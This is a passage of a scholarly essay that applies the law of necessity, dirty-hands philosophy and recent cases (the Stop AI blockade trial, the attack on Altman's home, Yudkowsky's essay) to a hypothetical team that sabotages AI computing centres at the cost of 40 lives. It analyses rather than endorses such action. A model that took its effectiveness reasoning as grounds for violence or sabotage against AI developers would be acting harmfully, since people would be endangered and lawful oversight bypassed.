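The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison. Coleridge had accepted that judges often have to set standards they could not meet themselves, but said that a judge's sympathy must not change the definition of a crime. If the law was too harsh on someone, he said, the Sovereign could show mercy.

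Condemning an act and then showing mercy has several advantages. The rule against killing stays the same for the next crew. People who were not in the boat and did not benefit from the death decide whether to spare the killers. Parker's relatives hear a court say that the men wronged him, which they would not have heard after an acquittal. Mercy can also be partial. The men's six months in prison reflected both the seriousness of the killing and their hunger, whereas a successful defence would have freed them.

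But nobody has a right to mercy, so it can depend on a defendant's popularity or a minister's mood. If the Crown always commuted such sentences, sailors would come to expect it, and commutation would work much like a defence. Condemning people and then showing them mercy therefore deters others only while the mercy is uncertain, and that uncertainty is cruel to defendants who deserve mercy.

The shutdown team in variant A has a better case than Dudley. Parker's death was the means by which the men survived, but the team gains nothing from the 40 deaths and would prefer to avoid them. The team also acts for everyone, including the people it endangers. Grove's objection is still a problem for the team, because the shutdown gains only six months. If the danger returned, another team could use the same argument to justify imposing another 40 deaths, and the argument sets no limit on how many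 times this could be repeated.

### Passengers on a hijacked aircraft

Germany's highest court considered whether a legislature could permit in advance the killing of innocent people. In 2003, an armed man in a small plane threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. He turned out to be confused and alone, and he landed peacefully. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law on hijacked aircraft. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if it appeared that someone would use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger.

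Six people who said they often flew brought a constitutional complaint against the state's power to shoot down hijacked planes, and won. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the power down, partly because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in this kind of emergency. The Court's more important reason was human dignity, which the German constitution declares inviolable. The Court reasoned that the hijackers have already made the passengers helpless, and that a state that shoots them down to save others treats them as objects too, denying their value as people.

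The Court called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board a "preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, because a person's life has the same protection however little of it is left. Officials on the ground would also rarely know that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that fighter pilots can learn very little about what is happening inside a suspicious aircraft, and that ministers might therefore order a shootdown too early.

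Both replies have counterparts in the shutdown case. Bank customers and hospital patients do not agree to a shutdown by using services that depend on a computing centre. The 40 people in variant A would have died in the catastrophe, but under the Court's reasoning that does not count in the team's favour.

The comparison is imperfect, because a missile aimed at a passenger plane kills the passengers deliberately, while the 40 are more like people on the ground whom the wreckage might hit. The Court would in principle have allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft carrying only attackers. It noted evidence that nobody should do so over a densely populated area if the debris was certain to harm people, but it treated this as a question about particular cases, not a reason to find the power unconstitutional. German law may therefore be less strict about unintended deaths than about deliberate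 ones, particularly where the deaths are only a risk.

The Court also left open two questions that matter for AI. The first was whether people might have a duty to give up their lives when an attack aims to destroy the whole community and its legal order. The Court did not need to answer this because hijackings do not threaten the existence of the state, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would. The second was whether a person who shot down a passenger plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. The ruling settled only that a legislature could not make the act lawful in advance.

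### A defence afterward and authority beforehand

Israel's Supreme Court had dealt with a similar gap seven years earlier. The country's General Security Service shook suspects violently, deprived them of sleep and tied them in painful positions, under internal directives that allowed this when it was immediately necessary to save lives. The government relied on the necessity defence in the criminal code, arguing that an interrogator who hurts a suspect to find a ticking bomb commits no crime and that society should encourage him to choose the lesser evil. It concluded that his superiors should therefore be able to tell him beforehand when he may do it.

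In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the president of Israel's Supreme Court, Aharon Barak, was prepared to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity. The defence might apply even if a bomb would not explode for weeks, as long as the danger was certain to materialise and there was no other way to prevent it. But he held that the defence gave nobody the power to use the interrogation methods at issue or to write rules for using them. In his view, necessity is for an individual who improvises when something unpredictable happens, whereas a directive is a general rule for situations that officials expect to happen again. Only the legislature could authorise such a rule.

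Barak thought an interrogator who exceeded his authority might still have a defence, but the defence would not make his actions authorised. One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, agreed that the directives were illegal but wanted to suspend the judgment for a year, so that the Attorney-General could approve exceptional methods in ticking-bomb cases while parliament considered the matter.

The two courts differ on what a legislature may do. The Israeli judges took no position on whether parliament should permit physical force, although any law permitting it would have to respect basic rights. The German judges held that no ordinary statute could permit killing innocent passengers. Both courts left room for a person who had acted without authority to defend himself at a criminal trial.

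For emergency action against AI, the most important practical difference between a defence and legal authority is that only authority can approve acts in advance. A defence applies to one act, after a court has heard the evidence, while authority covers a whole class of future acts and allows one person to order another to carry them out. An AI company therefore could not rely on the necessity defence in a criminal code to authorise a policy of disabling rivals' computing centres "when necessary". A rival that discovered the plan could ask a court to forbid it, and the company could not answer that a jury would probably acquit. The Israeli petitioners obtained a ruling against the interrogation methods in this way, without having to show that any interrogator was a criminal.

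The distinction is less sharp where necessity is a justification. If Fletcher is right that anyone may act on a justification, a person could read section 3.02 and conclude that he may break the law. He would have permission only in the sense that his conclusion would be correct if the section's conditions were met. He could not make anyone else accept his judgment, and a court that disagreed could convict him.

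Barak also said in his ruling that the Attorney-General could issue guidelines on when interrogators who claimed necessity would not stand trial. An interrogator who has read those guidelines knows in advance that he will not stand trial, which is very close to having the authority that the Court refused to find. A government that privately promised not to prosecute a shutdown team would raise the same problem, with even less public scrutiny.

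### When a state pleads necessity

States can plead necessity against each other. In 1967 a Liberian oil tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, ran aground outside British waters and spilled oil that threatened the coast of Cornwall. After other measures failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested.

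The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the modern test in Article 25 of its *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The International Court of Justice had already accepted an earlier draft of the test as customary law. A state may plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes the plea, or if the state contributed to the emergency.

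A successful plea means that the act was not wrongful, which makes it look like a justification, but article 27 leaves open whether the state must pay compensation. The test is stricter than section 3.02. The peril must exist, so the state's belief in it is not enough. The International Court of Justice has also said that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, although it accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. On the wording of article 25, a state that seriously harms another state's essential interests cannot rely on necessity, even if it saved something greater. If a state's own companies had been racing to build the same kind of AI, its opponents could argue that it had contributed to the danger.

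Necessity is also harder to plead for an armed attack, because Article 26 denies the plea to any state that breaks a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. The ban on aggression is the usual example. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross organisation concerned with the law of war, that law allows the plea only where its rules explicitly provide for it. A state that bombed a foreign computing centre would need another legal argument, such as self-defence.

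### Variants A and B in three legal systems

The table assumes that the milder step the team overlooked in B was lawful and that the American court applies the Model Penal Code as written.

| Variant | Model Penal Code | Canada after *Perka* | German code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probably justified | At most excused, if the peril was imminent | Justification doubtful because of the deaths; excused if the danger was present |
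| B | No conviction for intentional killing; possibly guilty of a lesser homicide | Probably no defence | Not justified; excused if the mistake was unavoidable, otherwise a lighter penalty |

In A, an American jury could weigh 40 deaths against the deaths of everyone and find the act justified, unless the legislature had ruled out the plea. A German court would find this harder, because under the 2006 judgment every life has equal value, and German lawyers generally refuse to say that many lives substantially outweigh a few. The team could more easily rely on section 35, since its members and their families would have died too. Prosecutors might reply that the team's company had helped cause the danger by competing in the same race.

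The American result in B is surprising, because the act was unnecessary and most theorists would allow the team only an excuse. Under Section 3.02, however, the act is judged by what the team believed and is justified except against charges of crimes of carelessness. If the team was so terrified that it was not even negligent to miss the alternative, it would have a complete justification for 40 avoidable deaths. German law fits the facts better, because the act remains unlawful and the court then considers whether the team could have avoided its mistake. A Canadian court would probably convict, since the team had a legal way out, and could take the team's fear into account only at sentencing.

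## Whether unlawful action against AI can pass the tests of necessity

Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail in August 2026 for blocking OpenAI's doors, had hoped to persuade a jury that she acted out of necessity. She did far less than the team in the shutdown case. Nobody died, and the police cut the chain off the door. But a shutdown team would have to pass the same tests, and trials like hers show which are hardest to meet.

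### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. She belongs to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI more capable than people. On Saturday 22 February 2025, she and other members went to OpenAI's headquarters, where the offices were closed, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in the city. Another member, Guido Reichstadter, said they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then chained the front doors shut, and the group sat down in front of the doors.

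According to the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement of the verdict, *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (2026), the police told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and the protesters refused.

Kaufmyn and her two co-defendants did not deny what they had done, and told KQED that they wanted a trial to draw attention to the danger. Stop AI had said in a notice about an earlier trial date, for blockades in 2024, that a necessity defence meant their actions were justified because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described the same defence as one that excuses illegal conduct, but the activists wanted a jury to go further and find that they had been right.

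They also wanted Sam Altman to testify about the danger. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. His lawyers objected, and the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence. The defence did get a well-known witness, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has warned for years about uncontrolled AI.

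Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. One of her co-defendants had missed a hearing in November 2025 and then disappeared. The group said he had assaulted another member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies.

On 9 June 2026, the District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech problems under the First Amendment. She received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven, and fines that she could work off with 128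 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

Before the trial, Kaufmyn said that she was willing to accept the consequences and cared mainly about getting her message out. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days. After the verdict, she said that she was surprised, given Russell's testimony, and disappointed in humans. Though willing to serve her sentence, she said before going to jail that she was not the one who belonged there, as reported in ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026).

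### Whether the jury could consider necessity

It is unclear whether Begert allowed the jury to consider necessity. Neither the prosecutor's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions an instruction on it. ynet reported that the jurors were not convinced Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. That suggests the defence put the argument to them in some form, but not that the judge told them they could acquit her because of it.

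Russell's testimony does not settle the question either. Judges do not always let him discuss extinction, and in April 2026 a federal judge in Oakland barred him from doing so in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Begert evidently had some reason to let him testify for Kaufmyn, but that reason need not have been a necessity defence.

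A California appeal court held that a defendant who had planned his trespass could not plead necessity, because he was not responding to an imminent emergency. But according to animallaw.info's summary, the court also held that he was entitled to tell the jury he had honestly, though mistakenly, believed that necessity made his conduct lawful. If the jury believed him, he might have lacked the specific intent required for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business.

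Kaufmyn faced the same charge, so her lawyer could have called Russell to show that her belief was sincere, even if the judge had ruled out necessity. The jurors would then have had to decide what Kaufmyn thought, but not whether AI threatens anyone. Stop AI had said that its trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction, but the jury might not have been asked that question.

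A second San Francisco trial shows that jurors may respond to protesters' motives without an instruction on necessity. Seven people had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours in April 2024 to protest against the war in Gaza. The judge declined to give the instruction, according to KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Gaza Protesters*. The jury convicted all seven of several misdemeanours but could not agree on two charges. Mission Local (2026) reported that ten of the twelve jurors wanted to convict them of felony conspiracy, and eleven wanted to acquit them of trespassing to interfere with a business. Sympathy may explain the votes to acquit, but the jurors may also have doubted that people who stop traffic on a bridge intend to interfere with a business.

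The bridge protesters each received 30 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, Richmondside reported. The judge told them the sentences were for their crimes, not their beliefs. Bobbie Stein, a San Francisco defence lawyer, thought the sentences were harsh enough to frighten others out of protesting. Kaufmyn, whose act inconvenienced far fewer people, received a sentence half as long.

### Why protesters' pleas usually fail

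The leading American decision on protest and necessity is *United States v. Schoon* (1991). About 30 people went into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American aid to El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood and obstructed the staff. A federal appeal court upheld the convictions and ruled that nobody can plead necessity for "indirect" civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. The Tucson protesters were not objecting to the rules about tax offices, whereas a black customer who sat at a whites-only lunch counter was defying the rule she opposed.

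The court gave three main reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted is not in itself a harm that a court can recognise. A protest of this kind cannot end the harm, because somebody else has to decide to end it. And protesters always have a lawful alternative, since they can try to persuade Congress to change the policy.

The OpenAI blockade was indirect by the court's definition, because Kaufmyn does not object to the law of trespass. *Schoon* does not bind California's state courts, and its first reason does not fit her case well, since OpenAI's research is a private project, not a policy of Congress. Its other two reasons fit much better.

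The blockade could not have prevented a catastrophe. The offices were closed, and OpenAI trains its systems in computing centres elsewhere. At most, the protest could persuade other people to act. Kaufmyn more or less accepted this after her trial, when she said that Stop AI would focus on the city's legislators because they were the ones who needed to stop the companies. She also could have protested lawfully on the pavement a few feet away, which would probably have done as much to stop OpenAI as protesting in front of the door.

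Imminence is the hardest test to apply to AI. In California, defendants must have believed they faced a real, specific and immediate threat, according to KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Protest Trial Opens in San Francisco*. Before the trial, Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported her, compared the companies to someone holding a gun to everyone's head. But someone with a year to act, unlike a person at gunpoint who has only seconds, can write to a newspaper, go to court or campaign in an election.

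Reichstadter answered that nobody knows which day will be the last on which people can still stop the race. This is a reasonable objection to measuring imminence by the date of the harm. If a system will escape control as soon as its training ends, and kill people a year later, the time to act is before the training ends. On this view, the test is whether waiting would lose the last chance to prevent the harm. But someone who doesn't know which day is the last can say the same thing every day. If courts accepted uncertainty about the deadline as proof of imminence, the test would exclude hardly anyone who sincerely feared AI.

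The shutdown team in variant A would find some of these tests easier to meet. The danger comes from a particular training run, the shutdown stops it without anyone else having to be persuaded, and by assumption nothing milder would have worked. A team whose shutdown kills 40 people therefore has a stronger case on effectiveness than a retired teacher who sits in front of a locked door. This is less perverse than it sounds, because necessity is a defence for people who avert harm themselves, and protesters can defend their actions as speech. But an activist who wanted to satisfy the effectiveness test would have to do something more drastic, which is a good reason for courts to apply the other tests strictly.

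The team's planning, which already makes an excuse difficult, would also count against a plea of necessity in California, where the appeal court denied the defence to a man who had planned his trespass. Preparing a legal argument beforehand can also count against a defendant. In the bridge trial, a prosecutor told the jury that the protesters had looked up legal justifications before the blockade, and treated this as evidence that they intended to commit crimes. Reichstadter's speech at OpenAI's door supports the claim that he sincerely believed in his right to act, but a prosecutor could also use it against him because it shows that he had thought about the defence before he needed it.

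### When courts have listened to climate protesters

Climate protesters have met the same objections, but a few American judges have been more receptive. In Boston in 2018, a judge heard 13 people who had tried to block construction of a gas pipeline and found them not responsible because of necessity. Prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so there was no jury and the protesters did not risk a criminal record.

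Ken Ward shut off an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016, and the trial judge did not let him argue necessity. An appeal court overturned his conviction in 2019 because a jury should have heard the defence. Ward had spent decades on lawful campaigns that he believed had mostly failed. Two years later the state's Supreme Court took a similar approach in the case of a clergyman who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil. It accepted that an alternative which has repeatedly failed may not be reasonable, and that a jury can consider a defendant's evidence of this. The judges in *Schoon*, by contrast, had assumed that asking Congress is always an alternative, however often it has refused.

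Getting the defence before a jury does not guarantee an acquittal. In Portland, Oregon, in 2020, a judge let five protesters who had obstructed a railway serving an oil terminal argue necessity. Most jurors favoured acquittal, but the jury could not agree. In Switzerland, a judge acquitted a group who had played tennis in a bank to protest against its fossil fuel investments. Higher courts reversed the decision, and the country's highest court held in 2021 that the protesters had not faced the immediate danger that the criminal code requires.

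The Washington decisions are the most useful to AI protesters, but they help people with a long record of failed lawful campaigns. Ward had one on climate change. Several of the bridge protesters had attended marches and sit-ins and called their representatives before they blocked the road. Kaufmyn has also protested for decades, but against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. Stop AI's blockades began in 2024, only two years after ChatGPT made most people aware of this kind of AI. In February 2025 it would have been hard to show that lawful attempts to stop its development had been exhausted.

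AI protesters also have a harder time proving the danger. The climate defendants could cite measurements of warming that had already happened. Russell can explain why he expects AI to be dangerous, but other experts disagree, and nobody has observed the event he fears.

### A lawsuit as the alternative

Some opponents of the AI race are now turning to the courts. In November 2026 four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to freeze the development of the most advanced AI. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the suit cites the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. If the suit succeeds, it will accomplish far more than chaining a door shut.

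The necessity defence is harder to use while the suit is pending, because a prosecutor can ask why the defendant did not join it, support it or wait for a ruling. The suit can't count against Kaufmyn in the same way, since it came 21 months after the blockade, although nothing had stopped her from looking for a lawyer in 2025.

Such a suit may fail. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were already sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happened. A court that finds the danger too speculative for an injunction is unlikely to find it imminent enough to excuse a crime, though protesters will say that the dismissal closed the last lawful route. A dismissal on other grounds, such as that these plaintiffs had no right to sue, would leave protesters with a better argument, because they could say that no judge had considered the danger.

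A court could still tell defendants that they should have gone to the legislature, as the *Schoon* judges did. That answer is reasonable when the harm continues for years and voters can reverse it, but weaker when the harm is permanent and might arrive before the next election. Defendants would have to convince the court of both points, which is unlikely because experts disagree.

### The attack on Altman's home

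The man accused of throwing a firebomb at Altman's home in April 2026 is in a very different position. Fortune (2026) reported that police arrested him about an hour after the attack outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. Fortune's reports date from the days after the attack and do not cover any later court proceedings, so they do not show whether he is guilty or how the case will end.

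His lawyers have pointed to a mental health crisis. This is a claim about his state of mind, and it does not imply that the attack was right or could have prevented anything. Their argument would be the same if he had feared something other than AI, whereas Kaufmyn asked people to judge her act by the danger from AI.

A mental health crisis is not a defence by itself. Under federal law, the accused must prove insanity, which requires a severe mental disease or defect that left him unable to appreciate the nature of his act or that it was wrong. Evidence that falls short of this may still bear on what he intended, or persuade a judge to give a lighter sentence.

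Groups that oppose the AI race had to answer for the attack even though they condemned it. Pause AI and Stop AI both said the man had never been a member, though he had posted on Pause AI's online forum. Fortune (2026) noted that the attack had brought new scrutiny of Stop AI's earlier blockades.

### Yudkowsky's argument that violence cannot work

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack on Altman's home. Critics had said that anyone who believes AI will kill everyone must approve of violence to stop it. He replied that this does not follow, because violence would not stop it. In his analogy, a parent whose child has cancer does not need to work out how certain the diagnosis must be before killing puppies becomes acceptable, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

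In legal terms, this is an argument about effectiveness. It has three premises.

A ban on superintelligent AI must work everywhere. If only Iceland allowed the research, a system built there could still kill people in every other country. Yudkowsky made this point to politicians who had proposed halting new data centres in the United States until there were sensible regulations. The politicians later added a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar rules.

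The second is that companies and researchers are replaceable. Yudkowsky expects that even Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would be replaced if he tried to shut it down.

Yudkowsky's third point is that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them for tax evasion. He concludes that a worldwide ban needs lawful force, and that adding private violence would only frighten people and turn them against the cause.

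He also explains his best-known proposal in these terms. In a 2023 *TIME* article, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Opponents have often accused him of calling for people to bomb data centres. He says he meant states enforcing a ban that already existed, not a man attacking one data centre in his own country while all the others kept running.

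### Objections from Yudkowsky's readers

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had underestimated the value of delay. One argued that if Google's laboratory closed while it was in the lead, the world might gain months to pass laws or make AI safer. Another thought the best researchers were hard to replace, because rich companies had tried to take the lead by hiring and failed. A third replied that China was only a year or two behind, and that delaying extinction by that long would not prevent it.

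The objection about delay has some force, because an act can be worth something without fully succeeding. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that reduced the chance of everyone's death by one in 200 million would save 40 lives on average, as many as would be lost in the shutdown case. If the average number of lives saved were the test, hardly any act against AI would be too ineffective to justify. The argument that an act would only gain a little time is therefore weak against someone who reasons this way.

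By the same arithmetic, an act that made extinction more likely by one in 200 million would cause 40 more deaths on average. An attack might do that by discrediting the people who want a treaty, or by leading companies to hide their work. Nobody can estimate such small changes in either direction, so a would-be saboteur can't use the calculation to decide whether to act. This may be the best reason for the courts to require a direct connection between the act and the harm it prevents, and to refuse to count a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

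Yudkowsky's claim that violence harms the cause is therefore more important than his claim that researchers are replaceable. He says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. A reader who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests do not work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but gave only a 40% chance that violence backfires. Others were more doubtful, suggesting that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works, and that victorious movements play down their own violence afterwards. The reviewer agreed that the studies provide little evidence about movements that combine peaceful and violent protest.

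Several readers objected to the third premise. One pointed out that Parliament fought Charles I in the name of legal limits that the king himself had broken, so a government is not always the side that follows predictable rules. A reader in Russia wrote that some laws there are written so that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they choose. State force can therefore be impossible to avoid. These are good reasons not to trust every state, but they don't show that a private group would be more predictable. They do suggest that Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would need courts or inspectors that its members could not ignore.

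The most basic complaint was that Yudkowsky had argued about whether violence works when he should have said that it is wrong. If futility is the only objection, someone who finds a method that works has no reason to hold back. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he does not draw this conclusion, citing an older essay in which he argued that people should not trust themselves to decide when the ends justify the means. One reader tentatively suggested that ordinary moral rules matter most in a crisis, because that is when people most need to trust each other, but Yudkowsky does not develop the point in his essay.

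### Actors who could stop everyone

If Yudkowsky's premises are right, an individual attacker's plea of necessity would almost certainly fail the test of effectiveness, even before a court considered the wrong done to the victim.

A state or company that could stop every dangerous project at once would satisfy the first premise, and the second would no longer matter because no project would be left to take over the work. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument about pivotal acts was about actors with this much power. His later essay is about people without it, so it is consistent with the earlier argument but gives no guidance on actors who have such power.

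The effects of an unlawful act may also not last. A company might stop every project for a month, only for them all to start again. Yudkowsky says that the force behind a ban must be reliable as well as universal, and a single act is unlikely to be reliable for long unless governments follow it with a law. The team in variant A gains six months, but whether that is enough depends on what governments do with the time, which the team does not control. Its position is therefore closer to Kaufmyn's than it first appears, because even though it can stop the training run by itself, it needs other people to change their minds to end the danger.

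The third premise is the main obstacle for actors with enough power. A state could announce which projects it will not tolerate and how it will respond, then give developers time to comply. Its strike might still be illegal, but the people it threatened could have avoided it. A company has no recognised authority to announce such rules, and rivals would probably treat the announcement as a threat and go to the police. The team in A could not have warned the three companies without giving them a chance to prevent the shutdown, and the 40 people who died could not have saved themselves by obeying any rule.

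## Right action that still wrongs people, and what is owed to them

Suppose a court accepts that the team in variant A chose the lesser evil. A mother whose son was among the 40 dead might agree with the court and still believe the team wronged him. Classifying the act as either justified or excused leaves little room for that belief. Some philosophers think she could be right about both, because an act can be the best one available and still wrong the people it harms.

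### A politician with dirty hands

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, gives the best-known argument for this view in *Political Action* (1973). He imagines a politician who wins an election by promising to end a colonial war and goes to the colony's capital to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to explode within 24 hours, and the authorities are holding a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes torture is wrong and has always said so, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

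Walzer thinks the politician can be right to give this order but still commits a moral crime by giving it. St Augustine thought a soldier should grieve over killing in a just war even though he had done no wrong, but Walzer's politician has done wrong, so sadness is not enough. He should believe he is guilty, and his willingness to bear the guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man. Walzer calls this condition "dirty hands", after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

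Real officials have faced similar choices. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, recalls the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, who in 2002 told his officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture. The kidnapper would not say where he had put an 11-year-old boy, and the deputy chief feared that the boy was about to die.

Walzer used a politician as his example because politicians act for other people and in their name, and because anyone who seeks office has in a sense chosen to face such decisions. He thought the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions where we might have to do terrible things. The shutdown team took such a position without anyone asking it to act for them, so if an elected leader's hands are dirty, the team's must be at least as dirty.

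### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer compared three traditions of thought about what such a leader should do with his guilt. For Machiavelli, a good man who wants to found or reform a state must learn how not to be good. Romulus, for example, murdered his brother and founded Rome. On Walzer's reading, Machiavelli never denied that such acts were bad, but thought that success brings glory and that people who praise the success tend to forget the crime. He did not say what the leader should feel or what penalty he should accept. People would probably praise an emergency actor who prevented human extinction in the same way, and few would remember the names of the 40.

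The German sociologist Max Weber described the political leader as a tragic hero who does harm to do good, gives up his soul, and suffers for it for the rest of his life. Walzer admires this leader's self-knowledge but distrusts his suffering, because the leader sets his own punishment. When a man sends others to their deaths and speaks of his heavy heart, people reasonably suspect that he is a hypocrite or that he enjoys the pain.

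Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* is about Russian revolutionaries, one of whom kills a grand duke with a bomb, as a real revolutionary did in 1905. They think the killing is both necessary and a crime, and they are ready to die for it, believing that their execution completes the act and clears them of guilt. Walzer considers this view extreme, but he prefers it to Machiavelli's, in which only prudence restrains the prince, and to Weber's, in which the hero can go on as long as he can stand the guilt. Because Camus's assassins accept a penalty, everyone has to think about what penalty would fit, and therefore about how bad the act was. Walzer also hoped that high moral stakes would make leaders slower to break the rules, though he admitted that politicians rarely face an executioner. Whether emergency actors should accept punishment is a separate question.

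Even an execution may do nothing for the people the killer has hurt. In Camus's play, the grand duke's widow visits the bomber in his cell, and he begs her not to seek a pardon for him. His death satisfies his conscience and his comrades, but it gives her nothing. He also probably would not have approved of the shutdown, because he held back on his first attempt when there were children in the carriage, and the 40 are much more like those children than like the grand duke.

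### Arthur Harris and the bombing of German cities

Walzer later became stricter about when dirty hands are permissible. His 1973 paper also covered a candidate who makes a corrupt deal over school building contracts to win an important election, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he came to think that only a "supreme emergency", a threat to the survival of a whole community, could justify dirty hands. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain faced such an emergency early in the Second World War, and that this justified bombing German cities even though deliberately killing civilians was still gravely immoral. Once the danger of a Nazi victory had receded, he thought the bombing was simply wrong. He didn't say when that happened, but the encyclopedia suggests roughly the end of 1941.

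Arthur Harris took over the British bomber force early in 1942. After the war, his country treated him and his crews coldly. The Past's *War Classics* describes this as virtual ostracism and traces it to Winston Churchill's belated doubts about the bombing campaign. Walzer saw some value in the coldness because, if no court will punish a leader or commander for a necessary crime, a country can at least refuse to honour him and so affirm that the rule against killing civilians still stands. He conceded that Harris had reason to complain, since Harris had done what his leaders wanted.

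Harris is an awkward example because, by the encyclopedia's dating, he took command just after the emergency had ended. His treatment may therefore show how a country disowns an unjustified act, which is much easier to defend than disowning a justified one. The dishonour also fell on the wrong people, or at least on too few of them. Peter Lee, writing in *Air Power Review*, considers Harris a scapegoat who publicly bore the guilt of others with greater responsibility. A government could likewise disown a shutdown team in public while privately welcoming the extra six months, and do nothing for the families.

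### Whether anyone can be guilty of doing right

In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), the philosopher Kai Nielsen rejected the idea that a right action can also be wrong. He thought that a leader who has to choose between two evils should choose the lesser, and does nothing wrong by choosing it. The leader may well feel guilty without being guilty.

This is hard to answer in variant A. Telling people that they did wrong normally means telling them that they should have done something else. If the mother says that the team wronged her son, Nielsen can ask what it should have done instead, and the only other option was to let everyone die, including her son. Nielsen can also explain why the team feels terrible. Decent people hate killing even when it is necessary. A driver who hits a child through no fault of his own may feel guilty for years, and his friends will rightly try to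 talk him out of it. It seems cruel to treat the team differently. Nielsen was not a utilitarian, so his argument does not depend on the belief that morality is only about maximising happiness.

Walzer had already argued that some guilt is more than a feeling. Some firing squads load a few of the rifles with blanks, so that no member knows whether he fired a lethal shot. A man who thinks the execution is right but hates to kill may fairly take comfort in this. Suppose a second man believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for an overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort him too, he cannot have taken the prisoner's innocence very seriously. The example shows that guilt can rest on a belief about what one has done, but not that the belief is true. Nielsen could say that the second man is mistaken about his guilt if his reason for taking part was good enough.

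The British philosopher Bernard Williams explained how the belief could be true. He thought that when two duties conflict and a person can keep only one, the other does not disappear. It leaves a moral remainder, something still to regret or put right. On his view the fault lies in the situation, so the person need not have reasoned badly. Williams gave regret a large role, but regret is weak evidence on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that parents may regret having to punish a child by withdrawing privileges without having done anything immoral.

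Eggert avoids this difficulty by starting with the victim's rights. She considers a runaway trolley that someone can turn away from five people towards one. Even if saving the five makes it permissible to turn the trolley, that reason has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed, which he has neither given up nor forfeited. Whoever turns the trolley breaks a duty to him and may therefore owe an apology and some effort to make amends.

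On this account, the team can act rightly and still wrong the mother's son, because "right" describes what the team should have done, given all the reasons, and "wronged" describes what it did to him. Nielsen could accept both descriptions and object only to the word "guilty". His real disagreement with Eggert would be about whether the team owes the families anything because of what it did to them, or should help them only as it might help anyone in trouble.

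Several philosophers have thought that such a debt exists. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that someone who rightly sets a duty aside can have a further duty to make up for it "somehow", as Coady (2018) mentions in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Robert Nozick called this further duty a duty to make reparations.

### The cabin and the dock

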